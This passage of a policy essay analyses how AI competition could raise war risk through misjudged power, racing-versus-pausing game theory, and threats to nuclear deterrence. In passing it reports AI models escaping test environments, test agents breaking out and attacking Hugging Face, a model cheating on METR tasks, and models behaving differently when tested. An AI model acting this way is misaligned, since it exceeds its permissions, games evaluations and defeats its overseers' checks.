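Fey and Ramsay have since answered these criticisms and moved on to models in which either side can start a war. In their 2011 paper, they object that a state that knows exactly how strong it is, as B does here, can't be called optimistic, so mutual optimism requires both sides to be uncertain. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, add that Slantchev and Tarar make their conclusion true by definition by counting A as optimistic exactly when it makes the risky offer. If there is even a slight chance that A also has a secret strength or weakness, mutual optimism and war no longer match neatly.

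They also notice that, oddly, more optimism can make war less likely in this kind of model. In the example above, if B is 50% likely to be strong and A knows this, A makes the low offer and the risk of war is 50%. If B is only 10% likely to be strong, A is more confident, and the risk is 10%. But this is true only if A's confidence is well founded. If A thinks B is 10% likely to be strong and the real figure is 50%, A makes the same low offer and the risk of war is 50%.

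Fey and Ramsay tried other definitions of mutual optimism, including estimates that add up to more than 1 and expectations so high that no deal exists. None of these definitions made mutual optimism both necessary and sufficient for war. Two states that both expect to do very badly may still fight, because the one that is slightly less weak makes a tougher demand to prove it.

Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, give an example that fits military AI quite well, although they had poison gas, tanks and early drones in mind. Two states face a new and unproven weapon. Each may be able to attack with it, only defend against it, or do neither. Each knows its own position and thinks its rival is equally likely to be in any of the three. The table shows a state's chance of winning.

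| The state | Rival can attack | Rival can only defend | Rival can do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can attack | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| Can only defend | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Can do neither | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The two states now share the prize equally, and either can go to war to get all of it. The average chance of winning is about 57% for a state that can attack and for one that can only defend, and about 37% for a state that can do neither. If a state loses the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting, the first two types of state expect to gain from war and are optimistic.

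However, only states that can attack will start a war. If a state can only defend, its choice matters only when its rival can't attack, because a rival that can attack will start the war anyway. Against a rival that can't attack, it has only an even chance of winning, which is too low to justify fighting. So two optimistic defenders stay at peace. A state that can attack goes to war even with a rival that can neither attack nor defend and expects to lose.

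In the second example, no state is optimistic, but war is still possible. Some states have a hidden weakness, and a sound state beats a weak one 65% of the time. War costs 10% of the prize, and a state's average chance of winning is at most 55%, so every state would rather keep its half. But if a sound state expects every other sound state to attack, its own decision matters only against a weak rival, where it has a 65% chance of winning, so it attacks too. If no state expects an attack, none attacks, so whether there is a war depends on what the states expect of each other.

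In Fey and Ramsay's models, a single state that may be optimistic about a war is enough to create some risk of one. They compare the search for mutual optimism to walking past offices that two students share. Someone who sees a lit office with both students in it might conclude that it takes two people to switch on a light, but a lit office with one student in it shows that one is enough.

A weaker version of Blainey's thesis still holds. War doesn't always follow when both sides overestimate their chances of winning, and it can start when only one side does, or neither. But disagreement about relative power remains dangerous, because rivals who cannot see each other's strength may make demands that the other side would rather fight than accept. The disagreement is hardest to resolve when a rival might be bluffing about its readiness to fight, or when the two sides would disagree even if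 they shared everything they knew.

### Private information, overconfidence and wishful thinking

A government may be optimistic because it has good private information, such as knowing that its new missiles work or that a neighbour has secretly promised to help. Its estimate is reasonable given what it knows, but would change if it learned the other side's secrets. AI could add to this kind of optimism. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems, and so overrate itself. The intruder would have good reason for confidence but could not explain it without giving the victim a chance to repair the damage.

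A government may also fail to consider what its rival's behaviour reveals. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (Serena, 2019) models rivals who draw no conclusions from each other's willingness to fight, and compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. When several people bid for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field, the winner is usually the one who overestimated its value most. Bidders who forget this pay too much. A player who made the same mistake in the dice game would go on playing with a 4.

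Overconfidence is a general tendency to rate oneself too highly, whatever the information. According to *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011), most normal people have what psychologists call positive illusions. They exaggerate their abilities, their control over events and their safety from harm, and groups and states may do so even more. In the paper's computer simulation of many competing states, overconfidence had advantages because bold states seized chances that states that judged themselves accurately let pass. This may help explain why overconfidence persists, but a strategy that succeeds over many small conquests could be fatal in a single war between nuclear powers.

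Wishful thinking is believing something because one wants it to be true. A leader who has already decided on war may accept reports of the enemy's weakness and reject the others. Overconfident people may correct themselves after a clear failure, but a wishful thinker has a reason to explain it away. In practice, overconfidence and wishful thinking are hard to tell apart. Fey and Ramsay's 2007 result suggests that ignoring bad news need not lead to war if the leader still draws the right conclusion from the rival's readiness to fight, but a wishful thinker is likely to dismiss that evidence too.

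These ideas are difficult to test on real governments because leaders' true beliefs are hard to observe. Dominic Johnson, then at Princeton University, and his colleagues instead ran a laboratory experiment. According to a 2006 *New Scientist* report that Daily Kos reposted, they recruited 200 volunteers to lead fictional countries in a computer war game. They compared how well each player expected to do with what the player did. Overconfident players were more likely to go to war, and they did worse in the fighting that followed.

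The players who expected to do best tended to do worst, according to another extract from the report, reproduced in Faceless Bureaucrat's *Overconfidence is a disadvantage in war, finds study* (2006). Men were more overconfident than women on average. The researchers took saliva samples to see whether testosterone explained the difference, but within either sex, testosterone levels were not related to how well players expected to do.

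The experiment supports only a modest link between overconfidence and attack. The researchers measured confidence but did not assign it at random, so some other trait may have made certain players both confident and aggressive. The players were also volunteers in a game, without advisers, armies or anything like a leader's responsibility for the result.

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) later asked people how they would respond to imaginary international crises. Those who were more confident that their chosen policy would work tended to choose more aggressive policies, and so did political conservatives. This agrees with the earlier result but doesn't replicate it, because the participants had no opponent whose strength they could misjudge. It also doesn't show whether the confidence came before the preference for aggression, since people who like the use of force may become confident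 that it will work.

### Russia's expected quick victory in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and its leaders seem to have expected the war to end within days or weeks. Airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, to open the way to the capital. On 26 February the state news agency RIA Novosti published an article celebrating Russia's victory, apparently by mistake, and quickly took it down. By early April Russia had withdrawn its troops from around Kyiv, but the war went on for years.

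William Burns, then director of the CIA, told Congress in March 2022 that President Putin had assumed that Ukraine was weak, that European governments were distracted, that Russia could withstand sanctions and that his modernised army could win quickly and at little cost. In the terms used above, Putin put *p* very high and *c* very low. If, to use invented figures, he put Russia's chance of winning at 0.95 and its cost at 0.05, he would have insisted on 90% of whatever was in dispute. If Ukraine gave itself only one chance in four and expected to lose a tenth of the prize's value in the war, it would still have wanted 15%, and the two demands would have come to more than 100%. One very confident government can therefore leave almost no room for a deal, even with a rival that is far from confident.

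The Russian government had plenty of opportunity to learn how difficult invading Ukraine would be. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014, and the United States had spent months warning publicly that an invasion would be costly. Burns thought that Putin's circle of advisers was shrinking and that questioning his judgement did not help their careers. Russia's expectation of a short war looks more like overconfidence and wishful thinking than a sound estimate based on secret information. That expectation also affected how Russia fought, because its troops did not bring supplies for a long war.

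Putin's confidence was probably not the only cause of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He also feared that Ukraine was permanently leaving Russia's influence, and Ukraine had little reason to trust a Russian promise to stop after a first concession. Many foreign experts had overrated the Russian army too. Cases like this one are hard to learn from because people remember the leaders who expected a quick victory and didn't get it, while equally confident leaders who won quickly seem in hindsight to have judged well.

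### What leaders mean by winning AI

Leaders now speak confidently about winning AI. In September 2026, during an argument over whether to regulate the technology, President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues also quote him as insisting that the United States is leading China "and all others" and will continue to do so. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called for measures that would speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In 2017, Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

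These statements are about who will win a race, not whether the United States or China would win a war, and it is unclear from them what the winner of the race would get. If the prize is a larger share of the world's software market, winning it changes neither side's chances in a war. If the prize is a better army, a government that thinks it is ahead may raise its estimate of *p* and lower its estimate of *c*, the two beliefs that can leave rivals without a deal. Putin came closest to saying that the race would settle everything else, but he did not say how a lead in AI would overcome another country's nuclear weapons.

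Such statements are also weak evidence of what leaders believe. A president has reason to say his country leads in AI even if it doesn't, because the claim attracts investment, discourages rivals and helps him argue against regulation. The people who would plan a war may have a much more cautious view. But a rival government can't be sure of that, and may prepare for the boldest interpretation of what it hears.

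When two governments both expect to win the AI race, each has a reason to wait, because it believes it will be stronger later. Expecting to win a war gives them no such reason. The danger grows when one government stops expecting to win the race but still thinks the winner will dominate the loser. It then has a motive for preventive attack, even if it is not at all confident of winning the war.

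## Where AI competition resembles nuclear rivalry and where it differs

People who talk about winning the AI race often compare AI with the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay in War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that this comparison has prevailed over more than fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Scholars use it too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear case. The comparison matters for deterrence because nuclear rivals can foresee roughly how an all-out war between them would end, and it is far from clear that rivals with advanced AI could.

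### The case for the comparison

Pruet and colleagues think the closest parallel to the present may be the beginning of the Cold War, when a range of powerful new technologies forced governments to rethink their security. This took decades, and the world needed a good deal of luck to survive several close calls. Strategists needed nuclear scientists to explain what the weapons could do, much as they now need AI companies to explain their models.

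A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian translation, rejects nuclear weapons as a model for governing AI but acknowledges several similarities. Nuclear technology and AI are both powerful and hard to control, both have peaceful and harmful uses, and a race for either can change the balance of power.

Fear of a rival also helped drive the Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be building them. According to Gibbons, Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. German scientists never came close to a bomb, but the Americans learned this only in late 1944, when their own project was far advanced. The United States could be making a similar mistake about China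 if Rendall and colleagues are right that Beijing is not yet racing to superintelligence.

Nuclear history is less reassuring than people who invoke it tend to suggest. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that treaties and inspectors were only partly responsible for limiting the spread of the bomb. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and got it. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. The essay warns that luck can run out, and Digi24's Romanian summary takes its title, *Norocul se poate epuiza*, from that warning. If luck helped to prevent nuclear war, rivals with AI could not count on the same result even if the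 two technologies were alike.

### Proof, ownership, use and speed

AI has caused no destruction comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. Models from several companies have escaped from test environments and reached the internet without permission, but the *Foreign Affairs* essay points out that these incidents did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects to equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It compares AI instead to nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause over the following months and years. Leaders therefore cannot foresee what a war between two states with advanced AI would be like, and they don't know which use of AI would matter most in it.

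Governments built nuclear weapons and still guard them closely. The US Defense Department uses the term "surety" for keeping them safe, secure and under positive control. Private companies build most frontier AI and make money by spreading it. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, as quoted by Gibbons, finds "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear world. Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model can be copied, so a thief can pass it on and adapt it while keeping the original.

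Gibbons sees one resemblance in how few people make the critical decisions. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others may use to harm millions. But a president faces voters, impeachment and officers who may refuse an unlawful order, while the head of a company answers mainly to investors. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

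Private ownership also makes it harder to predict what a state will do. The AI company Anthropic lost its Defense Department contract after it objected to uses of its models connected with autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which the courts found unlawful. A government trying to predict how the United States would use AI in a war therefore has to guess what companies and judges will allow, as well as what the president wants. It may also have to tell accidents from attacks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. If they had attacked a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have found it hard to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

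Nuclear technology has few uses, while AI has uses in almost every part of the economy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats this difference as a fundamental flaw in the analogy. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* likewise expects AGI to follow the path of earlier information technologies, which do not themselves cause physical destruction. AI's wide use makes a military build-up harder to recognise because a data centre, unlike a missile silo, may serve a bank, a hospital, an army or all three. Restraint also requires a greater sacrifice, because a state that slows its AI to calm a rival gives up economic growth as well as military power.

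AI also changes much faster than nuclear forces do now. Navies plan missile submarines decades ahead, while AI companies release new models every few months, so even an accurate estimate of a rival's AI may soon be out of date. Nuclear forces also changed quickly at first. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1960 both it and the United States had hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. In its pace of change, the AI rivalry looks more like the crisis-ridden nuclear rivalry of the 1950s than the steadier one that followed.

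A state that came second in AI could not count on using AI to retaliate, because a weaker model cannot be used to punish a rival with a stronger one the way a single surviving nuclear-armed submarine can. It would have to rely on its nuclear weapons, if it had any and AI had not made them vulnerable.

### Why AI power is hard to count

Two governments can foresee the outcome of a war more easily if they can measure what each would bring to it. Nuclear rivals could count warheads, missiles and submarines, and could use physics to calculate what a warhead would do. Some of their disputes also came down to a single number. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a nuclear test ban was the number of inspections each would allow on its soil per year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three.

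Nuclear weapons were sometimes hard to count. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs helped to show that the United States had more. Such errors mattered less once both sides had a secure second-strike capability. Nobody knows of a similar point for AI, beyond which extending a lead would stop mattering.

Hardware is the easiest part of AI to count. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million processors dedicated to AI. But two countries with the same number of processors may get very different results, because algorithms also improve quickly and companies can keep them secret. The same model can also solve many more tasks when it has more computing power to reason with before it answers. Its ability therefore depends partly on how much computing power its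 owner will use, which could be a great deal in a war, so a spy could not discover a fixed level of ability.

Pruet and colleagues suggest measures that would improve on counting processors. One, National Inference Compute, is how fast a country's models can produce output of a given quality. Another, Compute Mobilization Latency, is how long a government would need to turn computing power to national purposes in an emergency. A country with more computing power than its rival might still be slower in a crisis if that power is scattered among many firms. But the amount a country's models produce is a poor guide to what they have found. Pruet and colleagues warn that a rival may be unable to see from outside what discoveries have been made in a small data centre.

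Testers with direct access to a model also struggle to give it one score. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve in full. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model sees. The foundation published both results on the same day and treats the lower one as the fair basis for comparing models. A military planner might care more about the higher one, since an enemy would use the best software it had.

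METR, a research organisation that tests AI on long tasks, got an even wider range of estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these results as robust, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Better tasks would not fully remove the uncertainty, because an army might consider a model that breaks rules to finish a job either more useful or too dangerous to deploy.

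Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. A model's developers may therefore not know what it would do in a real crisis.

Washington and Beijing can both read the published scores of American models and the testers' explanations of why the scores differ, so these results do not show that the two governments will misjudge each other. The risk of misjudgment is much greater with a secret military model, whose owner has reason to hide its weaknesses and perhaps its strengths.

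### From test scores to the odds of victory

Even if two governments agreed on every test score, they would still not know *p*, the chance that one of them would win a war. Test tasks stay the same whatever the model does, whereas an enemy changes its plans, feeds the model false information and may bomb the data centre it runs on. *p* also depends on both sides' ships, supplies, training and geography, which a model's score doesn't measure. No formula converts a rise in that score from 60% to 90% into a better chance of holding an island. Danzig's point about absorption also applies, since the army with the better model may be worse at using it.

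The effect of better AI may also come in jumps. Pruet and colleagues discuss military traps, moves that look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. Suppose a planner must look twelve decisions ahead to see a trap. A commander whose AI improves from looking five decisions ahead to ten will still fall into it, but a further improvement to twelve would let him avoid it. A small lead could therefore decide a campaign or make no difference, and one could not tell which from a test score.

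Poor measurement may make a government cautious about going to war if it knows how little it knows. It becomes dangerous if each government chooses the figures that suit it. An official who wants to fight can cite 99.9%, and an official on the other side can cite 62.7% for the same model. Such disagreements are most dangerous in a limited conflict, where both sides may expect small losses.

### Loss of control as a shared disaster

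Rivals in AI could also both be ruined by accident, if one of them built superintelligence and lost control of it. This resembles mutual assured destruction because the state that caused the disaster would suffer along with its rival. But nobody would have to carry out a threat, so the danger would not depend on anyone's credibility, and nobody could promise to call it off. Mutual assured destruction discourages an attack, whereas the fear of losing control discourages building or deploying AI and could even encourage an attack on a rival that refused to stop.

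A danger can restrain leaders only if they believe in it. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no concrete experience of it.

It is also unclear whether leaders who did believe in the danger would hold back. Two recent papers that use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, reach opposite conclusions.

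Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first released in December 2025, concludes that shared ruin would not stop a race. In its simplest form, the model has two states that are about to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *q* it keeps control of its AI and wins a prize worth *V*, while the other state gets nothing. If it loses control, both states lose *D*. On average, the first state gets

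*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*,

and the second gets

−(1 − *q*)*D*.

The loss from ruin is the same in both expressions, so the difference between going first and going second is *qV* − *I*, which does not contain *D*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of keeping control is 80%, deployment costs 10 and ruin means a loss of 1,000. The first state can then expect to lose 130 and the second 200. Each state would do better by 70 if it were first rather than second, although both would be better off if neither deployed. That difference stays at 70 even if the loss from ruin is a million. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes that would lead a state to deploy even though it expects a loss. Here the range runs from 12.5 to 262.5. A worse catastrophe widens it. If the loss from ruin doubles to 2,000, the upper end rises to 512.5.

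Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives, so waiting is worth zero. If a first strike had an 80% chance of disarming the enemy and the other numbers stayed the same, the prize would have to be worth more than 262.5 to justify attacking, and more still if ruin were worse. Fear of ruin deters a nuclear attack because a state can avoid ruin by not attacking, whereas in Tan's race a state that holds back can still be ruined by its rival's mistake.

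The pressure grows if a state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of keeping control and its rival only 70%, the gain from going first rises from 70 to 170, and in this case racing becomes more attractive the worse ruin would be. If it instead put its own chance at 70% and its rival's at 80%, it would gain 40 by letting the rival go first.

Tan expects that even a serious AI accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by sharing the prize. If the loser received half, neither state would gain by going first. Tan's pessimistic result also depends on when the states decide, because at that point each compares deploying first with watching its rival deploy, not with a future in which both wait. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, who study the choice before a race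 begins. They find that cooperation can be stable if the danger of losing control outweighs the advantage of being first.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that pausing can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced, and no chance if it paused. Losing control does damage *D* to both states. Even when both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence.

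Racing improves a state's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues assume that when both make the same choice, the stronger state wins with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in computing power, research and other resources, and σ is uncertainty about the technology. Equal rivals have an even chance each. If σ is 0.1 and only one of them races, its chance rises to 82%.

Suppose equal rivals compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, so that *W* is 1. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. If one breaks the pause, it can expect about 0.69 − 0.12*D*. Keeping the pause is better when *D* is above 1.6, meaning that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Pausing alone is much less attractive. It cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% and lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, so it makes sense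 only if *D* is above 8.9. The formulas in the paper give these thresholds for equal rivals:

| Conditions | A state pauses if its rival does | A state pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | *D* above 1.6 | *D* above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | *D* above 0.8 | *D* above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | *D* above 0.8 | *D* above 2.2 |

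Below the first threshold both states race, and above the second both pause. Between the two, either outcome is stable because each state will do what it expects the other to do, so peace depends on how well each can predict the other's response. Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers both thresholds because a burst of speed is less likely to decide the race. Uncertainty about the outcome therefore makes restraint easier in an AI race, whereas in a nuclear standoff states keep the peace because they are certain that war would ruin them.

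Unequal rivals may make different choices. If the leader would win 90% of the time in an even contest and *D* is 2, the leader pauses to avoid catastrophe, while the trailing state races because this raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

The paper bases the 15% risk on expert surveys and admits that such estimates are very uncertain. It also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international safety summit that Britain held that year. This evidence is weak because the polls are American and provide little evidence about China, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence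 until scientists agree that it will be safe.

Both models allow the harm from ruin to far exceed the benefit of victory. They reach opposite conclusions because they differ on whether a state can lower the risk by holding back. Tan assumes that it can't, because its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at once. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses makes its own system perfectly safe and may still win. If pausing left the 15% risk unchanged, *D* would drop out of their calculation, as it does from Tan's, and racing would always be the better choice.

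More time for safety work would probably reduce the risk without removing it. If a pause cut the risk only from 15% to 10% and nothing else changed, equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race would keep a joint pause only if *D* were above about 6, instead of 1.6. Self-interest could still favour stopping, but only if leaders feared losing control much more than they hoped to win.

Neither model includes nuclear weapons. Tan assumes the winner would dominate the loser completely, so the loser could not retaliate. If the loser's submarines and missiles could still survive an attack, it would keep its independence and the winner would gain less. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, *W* would be smaller, and both states would have less reason to race.

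## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

A state that lost the race to build advanced AI could still protect itself with nuclear weapons if enough of them would survive an attack and reach their targets. Some writers think AI could remove this protection. An attacker would use AI to find its rival's missile submarines and mobile missile launchers. It would then destroy these and the missile silos all at once, or cripple the command system so that nobody could order a reply. Missile defences would shoot down whatever the rival still managed to launch. The attacker would escape serious retaliation and could impose its will on the rival.

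Fearon thinks AI is very unlikely to let a state disarm a nuclear rival that has prepared its forces well. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he complains that debate becomes impossible if people can assume AI has any power that physics allows, because they can then imagine a way for it to defeat every defence. He asks instead what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

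In contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in detail in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could make a disarming strike possible. He thinks the obstacle has been cost, not physics. By the mid-2030s, AI could do so much of the engineering that the leading country might build satellites, missiles and interceptors for about a tenth of today's price. The longer version of his argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, assumes only AI that can do most programming and routine office work, not superintelligence. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike.

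### Finding submarines

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why submarines are hard to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it and is full of other noise. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles and find every submarine at the same moment.

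AI might help find submarines by combining faint clues from many sensors. Pimpale would start with a constellation of satellites carrying synthetic aperture radar, which makes images at night and through cloud and can sometimes pick up the wake of a moving submarine. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a constellation in 2028. He would add lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light. It could reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Because satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, underwater drones would have to follow it.

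Winter-Levy doubts that a country could use AI with underwater drones and sensors to track its rival's missile submarines. Most underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. The rival could sabotage sensors in contested waters, or fool them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Fearon mentions a suggestion that, if submarines did become easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively.

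Other forecasts are more alarming. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and data analysis might expose both submarines and mobile missiles. Armed Forces Press (2025) reports a prediction that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a system that can follow quiet submarines across an open ocean, but that is only partly reassuring, because a navy that had one would keep it secret.

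*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, reports that during periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. This was easier then because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A review published by ISSF points out that this record shows how vulnerable submarines were then, and could be again, but not how vulnerable they are now.

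### The odds of sinking them all

Suppose a rival has five missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the result against one submarine has no bearing on the others, the chance of sinking all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In the other 23%, at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 99% sure of sinking all five, the attacker would need about a 99.8% chance against each, or one failure in 500 attempts.

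In practice the attempts would tend to succeed or fail together, because the attacker would use much the same sensors and software against every submarine. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the attacker sinks every submarine if a new detection method works and none if it fails, and that the method has a 95% chance of working. The chance of sinking each submarine is still 95%, but the chance of sinking all five rises to 95%, from 77% when the attempts are independent. In a milder case, the new method has a 90% chance of working and, if it works, gives the attacker a 99.9% chance of sinking each submarine. If it fails, older methods give about a 51% chance. The average chance against each submarine is again 95%, and the chance of sinking all five is 90%.

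Such a breakthrough also makes extra submarines less useful. If the attempts to destroy each submarine are independent, increasing the number at sea from five to ten cuts the attacker's chance of complete success from 77% to 60%. If every attempt depends on the same method, the chance stays at 95%. The defender would do better to buy a different kind of weapon that the method cannot find, or a decoy that fools the method and so saves the whole fleet.

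A state might not attack even if it had a 95% chance of disarming its rival. By Schelling's arithmetic, the 5% risk of retaliation is enough to deter a state that would lose more than 19 times what it hoped to gain. With a 99% chance of success, the loss would have to be more than 99 times the gain. If the rival's submarines could destroy dozens of cities, few gains would justify even a 1% risk of retaliation.

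The attacker also has to know its chances. A navy can measure part of the 95% by practising following submarines in peacetime, as the Americans did, but it cannot rehearse sinking all of them at once. For that it would have to rely on models and simulations, and Fearon argues that nobody could easily tell whether AI had made these more accurate or merely more convincing.

### Mobile launchers and silos

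Russia and China also keep nuclear missiles on large trucks that can hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. In peacetime these trucks mostly stay in garrisons, so Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would be the most feasible kind. The attacker would know where almost everything was except a few submarines at sea. Once a rival went on alert and sent its trucks out, the attacker would have to track them by satellite.

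A launcher that has been found can still drive away before a missile arrives. In a model from the RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), an attacker whose missiles take ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five of 100 kilotons, to be fairly sure of destroying one launcher. A hundred dispersed launchers would therefore take 300 to 500 warheads. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby could destroy a launcher, but the rival would be extremely alarmed to see such missiles gathering around its borders.

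The RAND study drew on three workshops held in 2017, where experts disagreed about whether AI could track such launchers. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought it could, while a group that included a leading AI researcher thought defenders would always find ways to fool it. In an early debate in War on the Rocks, Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued that there were too few pictures of missile launchers to teach AI to tell them from commercial trucks. Some of the AI researchers at the workshops expected simulated data to ease such shortages.

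The 2026 war with Iran offers more recent evidence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how, after the first weeks of heavy strikes, Iranians tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones overhead could find them. So the world's most advanced air force, using AI, was still hunting for launchers after a month of bombing. Iran's weapons may be easier to hide than a truck carrying an intercontinental missile. But the Americans could miss some and try again the next day, which an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power could not do.

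Silos are easy to find and hard to destroy, although they have become much more vulnerable. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. Better guidance, rather than AI, produced this improvement. If attempts are independent, firing two warheads at each silo raises the chance of destroying it to 99%. Against 200 silos, that would still leave two intact on average, and the attacker would have only a 13% chance of destroying all of them. Firing three at each silo would raise that chance to 82% but would require 600 warheads. Carr and MacDonald, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accept that many such technologies are improving but think it would take much stronger evidence to show that a new era has begun.

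### Striking everything at once

The attacker also has to destroy the silos before the missiles leave them. The United States, Russia and China all have satellites and radars that could let them launch on warning, which means firing their missiles after they detect an attack but before it lands. Pimpale argues that an attack could arrive too quickly for this. Submarines close to the coast could fire missiles on low trajectories that reach inland targets in about ten minutes, and he thinks leaders would need at least fifteen to assess a warning and order a reply. The attack would still require a very large force. Pimpale summarises a plan for an American attack on Russia, published by Lieber and Press in 2006, in which 2,890 warheads hit 799 targets. The United States would have needed more submarines at sea than the usual eight or nine.

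Fearon's main objection is that thousands of things would have to go right the first time. If such an attack had 1,000 essential steps, each 99.9% reliable and independent of the others, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them worked. Planners can add spare weapons to allow for failures, but they would have to guess how many, because no one can test the whole plan.

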